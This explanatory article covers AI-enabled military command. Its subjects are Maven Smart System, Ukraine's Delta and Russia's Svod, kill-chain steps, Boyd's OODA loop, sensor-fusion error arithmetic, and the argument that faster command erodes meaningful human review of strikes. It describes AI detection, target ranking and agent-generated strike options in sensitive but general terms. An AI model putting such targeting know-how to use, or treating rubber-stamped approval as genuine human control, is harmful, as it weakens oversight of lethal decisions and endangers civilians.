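# AI-enabled military command, live views of the battlefield and the risk of removing humans from decisions

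## Command, the shared battlefield picture and the human in the loop

AI-enabled military command is the use of artificial intelligence to help commanders follow a war and direct their forces. The software combines satellite images, radar tracks, drone video, intercepted signals and written reports into one continuously updated map, and some of it also proposes targets or plans. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military. Supporters expect such systems to let commanders act sooner than their opponents and on better information. Critics fear that decisions will come so fast and in such numbers that the people nominally making them will no longer be able to reject the software's proposals. Both views draw on ideas about command that predate the software.

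### Command and control, and the common picture

The U.S. Department of Defense defines command and control as the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over forces to accomplish a mission. In everyday military use, the phrase also covers the people, procedures and systems by which commanders learn what is happening, decide, and direct forces. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the U.S. Army's research laboratory, describes command as making decisions and ordering action, and control as monitoring that action and influencing it through feedback. The U.S. Marine Corps' 1996 doctrine manual, *MCDP 6 Command and Control*, likewise describes commanders giving orders, receiving news of their effects, and adjusting.

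Much of that news reaches a headquarters as a map. A common operational picture is a single display, shared across commands, that shows where a force believes friendly troops, enemy troops and civilians are. It lets a general and a distant subordinate plan from the same information.

The U.S. Marine Corps manual opens with a fictional campaign in which the battlefield display is misleading. A general looks at the wall screen and sees heavy enemy helicopter traffic along a single route, in weather that should have grounded it. The intelligence chief explains that the sensors registered a row of power lines, radiating and swaying in the wind, as helicopters. Elsewhere in the story, a computer estimates where unseen enemy units might be and gives each estimate a reliability score. The best score the operator has ever obtained is 45 percent. By evening the screen is full of red enemy symbols,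 but the general knows from visiting the front that many of those units can no longer fight. The Marine Corps warns that people who watch an event themselves have a feel for how uncertain they are, but people who receive the information second-hand usually lose that feel, and an impressive display makes the information look especially reliable.

Efforts to give commanders a computerised view of this kind date from the 1960s. Thom Hawkins and Alexander Kott, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, begin their history with the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, a sprawling collection of programs that several US agencies worked on from the Cuban Missile Crisis until the mid-1990s. In the late 1990s an Army laboratory experimented with an AI system that turned a sketched course of action (a proposed plan that a commander can choose, change or reject) into a detailed timetable.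 In the 2010s the Army built software to help staffs through the steps of planning. One research programme had no direct effect on command, though it led to Apple's Siri.

Hawkins and Kott favour AI in command, so their judgement that these three decades brought "relatively little success" carries some weight. The tools the Army did develop mostly collected and displayed information. Useful facts, such as how much fuel each vehicle had left, often never reached a computer. Nobody had put military doctrine into a form that software could apply, and soldiers who had trained on manual methods used them in battle. Machine learning saves programmers from writing every rule by hand, but it does not supply the missing data.

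### One strike, from sighting to crater

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017), an article by a serving Air Force officer, traces the scheme to the late 1990s, when General John Jumper wanted aircraft to hit newly discovered targets in under ten minutes. The saying at the time was that a strike within an hour took skill and one within half an hour took skill and luck, and many airmen thought Jumper's goal was unrealistic.

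Planners prepare most air strikes three or four days ahead and issue them in a daily order. The faster version of the chain is for targets that appear after the order has gone out.

Benitez gives the example of an air strike on 7 April 2003, two weeks into the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m., someone reportedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber received a new course at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target.

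Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, several people share the work inside such an hour. A sensor or an intelligence source first detects something that matches the commander's priorities (find). Staff in the combat operations division, the part of the air headquarters that runs the current day's flying, then point other sensors at it to confirm what and exactly where it is, and estimate how long it will stay vulnerable (fix). Sensors keep it in view (track), and if they lose it, the staff may have to start again.

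The "target" step can take longest. Staff check the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose an aircraft and a weapon, and ask for approval. Who can approve the strike depends on the target. The joint force commander can delegate the authority to the air commander, who can pass it down to the director of the air operations centre or the chief of combat operations, but some sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander. In the "engage" step, the headquarters confirms that the target is hostile and sends an order that the crew must receive and understand. In the "assess" step, sensors collect evidence of what the weapon did.

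In the Baghdad case, 48 minutes passed before the bomber turned, and the rest took about 12. Most of the hour was spent gathering information and getting permission. AI tools can shorten that stage, but it is also when somebody might discover a mistake. Hussein was not among the dead; American soldiers captured him that December.

Air Force doctrine acknowledges that a compressed decision cycle leaves less time for coordination and so raises risks, including those of hitting friendly troops, killing civilians and breaking the rules of engagement. A commander has to weigh these against the danger of acting too late, when the target has escaped or has already attacked.

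### Boyd's cycle and the case for speed

The belief that the faster side wins owes much to John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot who became a theorist of war. Boyd described conflict as a contest between two sides that each repeat a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Each side takes in information about itself, the enemy and the surroundings (observing), works out what it means (orienting), then decides and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again.

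Boyd valued speed for its effect on the enemy's mind. A briefing chart reproduced on the website Slightly East of New (2010) advises operating at a faster tempo than the adversary, because this makes one's own side look ambiguous and prevents the adversary from forming a mental picture that keeps up with events. The U.S. Marine Corps adds that the advantage compounds. If an attacker changes direction every four hours and the defender needs six to respond, each response meets a move the attacker has already abandoned, and the defender falls further behind with every round. A small difference in speed can therefore be enough if the faster side exploits it repeatedly.

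The same manual attaches conditions. Speed matters only relative to the enemy, patience is sometimes right, and the aim is "not merely rapid action, but also meaningful action". These conditions were often lost as the theory spread. Polk's *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, a study by an Army major, found that most of the US services adopted the four-step diagram simply to describe the command process, while the Marine Corps accepted much more of the theory. *OODA Loop* (2010), from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, gives the usual oversimplification: "the shorter OODA loop always wins".

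In the briefings that Air University Press published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop", since it shapes how people observe, decide and act. By orientation he meant the images of the world that people form from their inheritance, culture and experience as well as from events. On this view, a side that has misread its situation gains little by going through the loop faster, because it will act on the misreading more often.

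Boyd also scorned equipment as a remedy. After several American failures, including the evacuation of Saigon and the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages in Iran, he complained that the institutional response was always more sensors, computers and displays, tied into one giant system. He preferred to build trust and shared experience, so that subordinates could act on a commander's purpose with few explicit instructions.

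Analysts disagree about how far any of this counts as evidence. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) reviews critics who find the cycle too abstract to test and of little use beyond air combat. Defenders reply that Boyd offered an analogy for how commanders and organisations think, not a tested model. An analogy can explain why speed might help, but a general cannot use it to work out how many minutes are worth saving or what to give up for them.

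### Seeing, understanding and judging

Military writing about "situational awareness" often conflates three things. The first is seeing where things are, such as a white car at a crossroads. The second is understanding what they mean, such as whether the driver is carrying a bomb or water. The third is judging what to do, given the mission, the law and the chance of being wrong.

The U.S. Marine Corps made a similar separation in 1996, ranking information in levels from raw signals, through plotted and analysed data, up to understanding. According to its manual, machines would do well at the bottom levels, help somewhat in the middle, and have no part in the judgment needed at the top. Current models interpret reports and recommend actions, so the ranking is dated as a division of labour between people and machines, but it remains a good way to sort errors.

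A drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows why the sorting is useful. US forces were expecting another attack after one at the city's airport had killed 13 Americans three days earlier. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a strike cell in Qatar made a series of assumptions over eight hours, and the resulting strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The U.S. Air Force (2021) concluded that the cell had relied mainly on its interpretation of intelligence and of the movements of a vehicle and the people in it. The vehicle, its occupant and its contents had posed no threat.

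The cell could see the car but misjudged what it was doing. The investigation attributed this to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, along with execution errors and breakdowns in communication. It found no breach of the law of war. Kaufman and Liebermann, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, report that the review also found evidence of children at the site two minutes before launch, which the cell had missed. One strike cannot show how common such errors are, but this one shows that people can watch for eight hours and still hold a false belief, so a longer or sharper look does not guarantee understanding.

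Johnson expects machine prediction and human judgment to become harder to tell apart as armed forces come to depend on AI. For example, if software labels a building an enemy headquarters, an officer deciding whether to strike "the headquarters" has already accepted the most important part of the case for striking it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of this software is decision support, which sorts information or recommends actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. One example is the planning tool that McDowell and colleagues propose. It would generate and compare courses of action almost instantly, staff would correct them, and people would make the final choice.

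Three common labels describe a person's role in an automated system's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person is involved once the system is running. For example, a battery that defends a base against missiles may wait for an operator to press a button, fire after a countdown unless the operator cancels, or fire without any operator involvement.

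The same weapon can operate with or without a person in the loop. Benitez imagines missiles that launch first and look for their target in flight. If a missile sends its evidence back and waits for permission to attack, a person is in the loop. If commanders gave permission before launch, the same missile can find and attack its target without further approval.

The labels describe a procedure but not what the person can do within it. Suppose an officer receives 80 strike recommendations an hour, which allows 45 seconds for each without a pause. Each recommendation appears as a location and a category, with the supporting evidence one click away, and the officer approves all 80 without opening any of it. The officer is in the loop by definition, because no strike goes ahead without approval, but automatic approval would have produced the same 80 strikes.

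A high approval rate does not by itself show whether an officer is exercising control, because a careful officer would also approve every recommendation if all of them were sound. The test is whether the officer could have caught a wrong one. If the fifty-third recommendation had been wrong, a careful officer would have had some chance of catching it, but this one had none. By the same test, a person on the loop, watching one slow-moving system with a working stop button, may have more control than the officer who signs everything.

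Effective human control, as opposed to formal approval, means that a person has the time, information, skill and authority to reject what the system proposes. The time available, or decision time, runs from learning of an event to the last moment when a decision can still matter. It must be long enough for the person to read the evidence and, if something looks odd, ask a question and get an answer.

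Information means the evidence behind a recommendation, preferably including some that did not pass through the same system. In the Marine Corps story, the screen shows helicopters, but the intelligence chief can show the general an aerial photograph of the power lines that are actually there.

The chief also says that he has seen this error before. That experience is part of his skill, which includes knowing how the equipment fails as well as how it works. Skill has to withstand automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking or to miss problems it doesn't flag.

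Authority is the power to refuse and have the refusal take effect. A lieutenant in the same story crawls to the edge of a clearing and finds that the hill she must attack is deserted. She radios that the planned bombardment is unnecessary, but the battalion has a set way of doing things, and a change would disrupt its timetable. She has the information and skill to make the decision, and 20 minutes to spare, but it belongs to somebody who cannot see the hill. Air Force doctrine tries to avoid this by giving the authority to engage to whichever command post has the best information.

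Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing to meet another. Cutting the officer's load from 80 recommendations an hour to 20 would allow three minutes for each, but the extra time would change little if the evidence were missing or if headquarters treated every refusal as a fault.

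## How AI builds and updates a live picture of a theatre of war

A theatre is the whole region in which armed forces fight a war or campaign. No single sensor can see all of it, so a live picture has to combine data from many sources, often in incompatible formats. Software has to find objects in this data, match sightings of the same object, track each object between sightings, add information from existing databases, and draw the result on a map. Language models and software agents can then use the map to suggest what to do.

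### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more footage than analysts could watch. Some of it went unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Special operations troops in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project. The software improved enough to spot a person hiding in bushes during a raid whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

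At first, users saw the detections in their existing video software. In 2018 the project began working with Palantir and others on its own display, which became the Maven Smart System. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters for rapid deployments, started testing it for targeting. The project also began training models on satellite photographs, because satellites are harder to shoot down or jam than drones.

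The platform has since replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). One shared picture for all US forces is still an aim. Anonymous sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) caution that the Pentagon has disclosed very little progress in moving from fragmented deployments to use at scale.

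### From sensor data to a symbol on the map

In 2024 the Maven installation at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and CSIS reports that the number has grown significantly since. The sources have different weaknesses. Cloud blocks an ordinary camera but not synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes. A satellite in low orbit sees a given place for only a few minutes at a time, while a drone can stay overhead unless it is jammed or shot down. An intercepted radio signal shows that a transmitter is operating but may give only a rough location.

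A force also has to collect data on itself. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, notes that US forces have struggled to see where their own units are because the location data came from several systems. Maven puts that data on one map. Since July 2026, Marine units have had to report their operations through a Maven application called ODIN. Terrill (2026), in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*, explains that Marines enter structured data instead of writing a narrative, and the software adds it to a dashboard that commanders can watch. Structured data reaches headquarters faster than a narrative does, but it may leave out uncertainty that the narrative would have expressed.

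The next step is detection, in which a computer-vision model scans an image, marks anything that resembles an object it has been trained to find, and assigns it a class, such as missile launcher, towed gun, radar or ship. On the Maven screen, the object appears inside a yellow box. The main reason to scan images with a model first is their volume. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

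Analysts then accept or reject the detections, and developers use these decisions to improve the model. Models tend to do worse on scenes unlike those they learned from. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed and worked with the developers to fix it. In tests summarised in *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, Maven identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its success rate was lower outside deserts. Those results date from 2024 or earlier and do not measure current models.

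Software still has to combine detections from different sensors into one picture. 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (2026), a Chinese military newspaper article on the US military's use of Maven, describes how the system aligns the data in space and time, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts. Suppose a drone films a launcher at a crossroads at 10:00, and a radar satellite detects a large vehicle two kilometres to the north at 10:03. The software converts both positions to the same coordinate system and both times to the same clock. It can then check whether one vehicle could have made the trip (it would need to average 40 km/h) and whether the two sightings match in size and shape.

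The software can wrongly merge sightings of two launchers into one, or show one launcher as two because it failed to match the sightings. Similarly, when a patrol's sighting reaches the map directly and again inside an intelligence summary, one observation can look like two that confirm each other.

Tracking fills the gaps between sightings. A typical tracker estimates an object's position and speed, projects them forward, and corrects the estimate when the next sighting arrives. The longer the gap, the larger the area where the object might be. If a truck labelled "launcher" and a similar truck pass under a bridge and take different roads, the tracker can attach the label to the wrong one, and later sightings of that truck will seem to confirm that it is the launcher.

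Much of the map comes from databases rather than current sensors. They hold the locations of bases, headquarters, bridges and air defences, as well as the no-strike list of places that forces must not attack. Storing this information makes sense because buildings do not move, but somebody has to check whether their use has changed.

In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, targeting officer Christopher Chabrier-Montijo describes how a staff used the finished display in about 2023. After a satellite passed and the algorithms processed its image, the detections appeared on a live layer that the whole staff could see. The artillery intelligence officer and the imagery analysts checked them against standards the commander had already approved. These set out which targets matter most, what makes a sighting good enough to act on, and how to attack each kind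 of target.

Detections that passed went to Target Workbench, a board inside Maven for managing and prioritising targets. From there they went to the artillery's firing software or over a data link to aircraft. In a January 2023 exercise, the corps sent targets this way to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and to a B-52 bomber, which dropped live weapons in North Carolina.

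### Recommendations from language models and agents

When a user selects a detected target in Maven, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, order an attack, and watch the result, all in the same program.

Language models allowed Maven to suggest targets and plans as well as weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* dates the addition of Anthropic's model Claude to late 2024. Users could then generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*) that Maven can also search large collections of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action.

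Errors in this text are harder to spot than errors in an image. An analyst who doubts a yellow box can look at the vehicle inside it, but checking a summary of 200 reports means opening the reports, which uses up much of the time the summary saved.

An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task in a series of steps, often without a person prompting each one. Maven includes a tool for building agents, and in June 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called, announced a more ambitious set called Agent Network. According to its release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, these agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department adds that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

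That assurance concerns the final choice, but software that scans continuously also chooses which developments to bring to a commander's attention. If agents pick three events out of 400, the commander can reject all three options and still never learn about the other 397 events.

The release says there will be rigorous testing but reports no results. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme says people across the department are enthusiastic about agents, but that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. The official expects that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

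The underlying models can also change. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In response, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and DefenseScoop later reported that the Pentagon was preparing to move all classified AI work to other models by October. A replacement may make different mistakes, so staff who have learned where one model fails have to learn where the next one does.

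### Delta, Svod and other systems

Ukraine's equivalent, Delta, began closer to the front. A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka started it in 2016. The defence ministry took it over in 2023, and the country's defence sector had officially adopted it by August 2024, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. Soldiers can use Delta on a phone, tablet or laptop, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Defence Tech Ecosystem*.

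The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day* reports that troops add more than 8 million objects to the map each month, or about three a second, and that Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. An AI platform called Avengers detects enemy objects in video. Since early 2026, a module called Mission Control has recorded drone missions and their results, which units previously reported on paper. Developers also use Delta's data to train AI models. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models on the Avengers Labs platform* describes a training set of 5 million labelled battlefield frames, most of them from Delta.

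Janes, a defence news publisher, reports the ministry as saying that a detector trained this way processes more than 100,000 drone streams a month and finds 70 percent of all targets in real time. If the ministry counts streams the same way in both cases, the detector processes only about one in twenty of the streams that Delta carries. The 70 percent figure also does not measure how often the detector flags something harmless.

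Russia announced Svod, its own system for front-line commanders, in August 2025. *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet United24 Media, relays Russian defence ministry information that the system is meant to combine data from satellites, aerial reconnaissance and other sources. NATO C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre for the study of command, considers Svod's purpose very similar to Delta's. Available reports suggest that Svod's AI mainly filters data and ranks targets.

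CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds it unclear whether Svod is new or a reworking of earlier projects. A predecessor reached production by 2018 but performed poorly in the field, with unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and little resistance to electronic warfare. CSIS therefore suggests judging Svod by whether Russian units begin to decide faster and coordinate better, rather than by official announcements.

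NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025 (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). It reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, with clearance for classified networks, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. The system links command systems across the alliance and can run models from different suppliers, including France's Mistral (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*).

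Evidence about China comes largely from what its armed forces have tried to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. The army sought, among other things, decision-support systems, better sensors and software to merge data, but the requests do not show whether any of these work. CW Pakistan, a news site, describes a March 2026 paper from China's National University of Defense Technology on a command aid for battalions. The aid uses language models to rank incoming information and point out what the commander still doesn't know. The paper's publication does not mean that any battalion uses the aid.

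### Why a second sensor helps, and when it doesn't

Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector flags 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles. It produces 90 true flags and 99 false ones (1 percent of 9,900), so only 48 percent of its flags are right.

A launcher is 90 times as likely to set off the detector as any other vehicle is, but other vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to 1, so even a detector this accurate produces slightly more false flags than true ones. Early Maven was wrong more than half the time, which could likewise reflect rare targets as well as weak software. The share of correct flags also changes during a war. If an army destroys and clears away 50 of the launchers, the same detector will produce 45 true flags and 99 false ones, and only 31 percent will be right.

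Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates, and the system keeps only the vehicles that both sensors flag. The second sensor also flags 81 of the 90 launchers the first one found, but only about one of the 99 vehicles the first one flagged wrongly. The share of correct flags rises to about 99 percent, but the system misses 19 launchers instead of 10.

This gain depends on the sensors being independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely. A good decoy breaks that condition, because a dummy launcher with the right outline and metal reflectors can fool both a camera and a radar. If 20 of the 99 false flags came from such decoys, all 20 would pass the second check, and the share of correct flags would drop to 80 percent. A "second sensor" that is really another program reading the same image or the same old database entry adds nothing.

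| What the staff relies on | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Two independent sensors that agree | 81 | about 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors that agree, with 20 decoys that fool both | 81 | about 21 | 80% |
| Two programs that repeat one source | 90 | 99 | 48% |

A commander who sees only "confirmed by two sources" cannot tell which of the last three rows applies. To find out, the staff has to trace each confirmation back to the original observation.

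中国军网 reports that Maven's recognition accuracy drops markedly under strong jamming, in cities where the view is blocked, and against camouflage and deception. The article gives no figures, and a Chinese military newspaper has reason to emphasise an American system's weaknesses, but these difficulties are plausible for any similar system. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, adds that highly networked command systems create new opportunities for false signals, intrusion and data manipulation. An opponent who gets into a shared database could simultaneously mislead every headquarters that uses it.

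Jamming can also cut off information. When a drone loses its link, the map stops receiving new sightings from its area. Unless the display marks the loss of coverage, an area nobody is watching can look the same as one with no enemy in it.

### Old information on a fresh screen

A correct detection also becomes less useful as it ages. A vehicle driving at 60 km/h may be 5 km away five minutes after it was last seen. If it could have gone in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres, and after ten minutes the circle is four times as large. Roads and terrain narrow the search, but a sharp symbol on the map at the last known position still makes the vehicle's location look more precise than it is.

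A map described as "live" can be hours out of date. On the 18th Airborne Corps' live layer, staff saw each detection as soon as the software had processed the image, but the satellite might not pass again for hours. In the meantime, the map could keep refreshing without a new observation of the target.

A display can show such doubts. It can print the time of the last sighting beside a symbol, fade the symbol as the sighting ages, or surround it with a growing circle. It can also show the detector's confidence score, since otherwise a yellow box looks the same around a doubtful match as around a near-certain one. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023) advertises warnings about the "decay time of intelligence" and a view that shows how recent the information on a target is, together with the no-strike list. This is a sales brochure, so it shows that the company offered these features, but not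 that staffs set them well or pay attention to them.

It is hard to choose how old information should be before the system warns that it may be out of date. The position of a mobile launcher may be useless within minutes, but a bridge will probably still be there next year. Information about a building's use falls between the two, because the occupants can change without any difference visible from above.

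The date on a record can also be misleading. If an analyst copies a 2014 assessment into a new database in 2026, the record is new but the observation is 12 years old. A warning about old information would not trigger if it were based on the record's date. To be useful, it must be based on the date when somebody last checked what the building was for.

A display that refreshes every second can still show some information that is ten years old. US forces struck an Iranian girls' school in 2026. Defense One (2026) reports that the building had been fenced off from a military base some time between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change.

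## The argument that faster command pushes people out of decisions

Finding out when somebody last checked a building's use takes a few minutes. Many writers on military AI expect commanders to have fewer and fewer minutes for such questions. Their argument has five steps:

1. A live picture lets a side act sooner.
2. Acting sooner brings an advantage, so rivals speed up to match it.
3. Once software has sped up everything else, human review is the slowest step.
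4. Commanders shorten the review or drop it.
5. With less review, more errors get through, and some of them cause unintended escalation (an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict).

According to this argument, people can be pushed out of decisions even if no one wants that, because each commander reacts sensibly to pressure from a rival. The argument can fail at any of its five steps, and the objections to each step are different.

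### Acting sooner

The Strategist's *AI in theatre* (2025), an Australian article in a series that Microsoft supports, takes an optimistic view of faster command. It argues that AI can compress decision cycles from hours to seconds, and that the side that completes its cycle fastest, and with confidence, gains the initiative. It also acknowledges that speed alone guarantees nothing, since an enemy can jam satellites and feed false data to sensors.

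Richard Farnell, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that officers can look at the same display and reach incompatible conclusions because they start from different assumptions and answer to different superiors. He imagines a rival declaring a three-day exclusion zone in the sea around some islands. The US president could contest the zone, show a presence without entering it, or stay outside and apply pressure elsewhere. Before software can usefully compare these options, somebody has to decide what the United States wants and how much risk of escalation it will accept. If the staff skips that discussion, it may get technically sound plans for the wrong problem, which Farnell calls "tempo without coherence".

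Many military decisions are narrower than this. If a commander has already approved missile launchers as targets and set the standard of evidence, officers who see a launcher don't need to debate the aims of the war. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, accept that machines can replace people where a problem is well defined and data are plentiful, though they think war seldom offers both. At the strategic level, Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts but not to end surprise attacks, because the data needed to foresee them are often missing or corrupted. A live picture is therefore more likely to speed up the search for familiar kinds of target than decisions about the war's aims.

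### Matching a rival's speed

Boyd's cycle is the usual reason given for thinking that the faster side wins. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries about what happens when both sides believe it. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors hand control to machines and "their decisions are bad, but they're faster". If speed makes up for poor decisions, even a careful military may have to hand over control too.

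Warships have had an automatic mode for shooting down missiles since at least the 1980s, because several missiles can arrive too quickly for a crew to respond. Scharre imagines that in several decades an entire front could work similarly, with thousands of drones on each side reacting to one another. Commanders would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but too slow to intervene in individual moves.

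Some Chinese writers use the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which faster command pushes people out of decisions, and *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a report on China's military AI, takes its title from the term. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the idea to "certain" thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), who expect human cognition to fall behind the pace of combat. The PLA also recognises the importance of cooperation between people and machines. Its researchers see AI-enabled command as the next major development but a distant one, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*. The term is evidence that some Chinese officers take the argument seriously, but it doesn't establish that China plans to remove people from command.

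Lindsay objects that a race for speed could undermine the AI that drives it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) discusses eight conditions under which machine learning tends to work well, one of which is that the pattern a model has learned should not change quickly. If AI makes both sides adapt faster, its training data goes out of date sooner. For example, if an army changes its camouflage every week, its opponent's detector will have been trained on vehicles with the old camouflage.

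That might limit the value of speed, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the race. Scharre points out that armed forces never really know what will work until they fight. A general who is unsure whether speed will decide the next war may still buy it as insurance, and a rival who sees this may do the same.

### When review takes most of the time

Suppose a headquarters takes 60 minutes to get from a sighting to an order. The staff spends 50 minutes collecting and comparing information and preparing a proposal, and an officer spends the other 10 reviewing it. If AI cuts the staff's work to 2 minutes and the review still takes 10, the whole process takes 12 minutes, and the review's share of it rises from 17 percent to 83 percent.

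| Process | Other steps | Review | Total | Review's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 min | 10 min | 60 min | 17% |
| AI speeds up the other steps | 2 min | 10 min | 12 min | 83% |
| The commander also halves the review | 2 min | 5 min | 7 min | 71% |
| The commander drops the review | 2 min | none | 2 min | 0% |
| AI speeds up the staff work, but the aircraft is an hour away | 62 min | 10 min | 72 min | 14% |

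Before the software arrived, halving the ten-minute review would have shortened the process by 8 percent, and few commanders would have accepted extra mistakes for that. With the software, halving the review shortens the process by 42 percent. Better software can't save much more time, because even if it did the staff's work instantly, the order would still take ten minutes to review.

The number of proposals creates a separate problem. Software that completes one every two minutes produces 30 an hour, while an officer who spends ten minutes on each can review six. A headquarters could keep up by assigning five officers, but each target would still take ten minutes to review.

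A headquarters can save some time by running review alongside the analysis. A lawyer can check the no-strike list while analysts confirm what a sensor saw. This works well when the analysis takes 50 minutes, but it can save at most two minutes when the analysis takes only two.

The calculation also leaves out what happens outside the headquarters. If the nearest aircraft is an hour away, review falls back to 14 percent of the total time. The review may not delay the strike at all, because the officer can keep checking during the flight and call the aircraft back. If allied governments need two days to agree on a strike, a ten-minute review adds little to the wait.

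Goldfarb and Lindsay take this view of war as a whole in *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, an essay for The National Interest. They write that Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine without planning for determined resistance, and that faster resupply could not have made up for this. They blame Russia's intelligence failures more on an insular leadership than on poor data or analysis. They also argue that AI was helping to prolong the war by strengthening Ukraine's ability to resist.

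Slow logistics and politics limit what an army gains from faster command over a whole campaign, but in some engagements there is still pressure to take people out of the decision. If a gun crew has shells ready and an enemy launcher in range is about to drive away, there is no flight time during which someone could review the strike without delaying it. The time a review takes matters most when the weapon is ready, the target will soon be gone and permission to strike that kind of target already exists.

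### What commanders do with the time they save

A commander under pressure to cut the review can still refuse. In the example, AI saves 48 minutes. If the headquarters gave half of that time to the reviewing officer, the officer would have 34 minutes instead of 10 for a more careful review, and the whole process would still take 36 minutes instead of 60.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that "in a perfect world" software would take over technical details and people would spend more time on larger choices, such as whether an attack complies with the law of war. A headquarters could instead use the saved time to process more targets. At 12 minutes per target instead of an hour, it can process five in the time one used to take. If superiors praise the headquarters for the number of targets it handles, its staff have a reason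 to process more targets rather than review each one for longer.

The best-known argument for keeping people involved comes from economics. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the type of vehicle in a blurred photograph. Judgment means deciding how much each outcome is worth. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet or carrying one.

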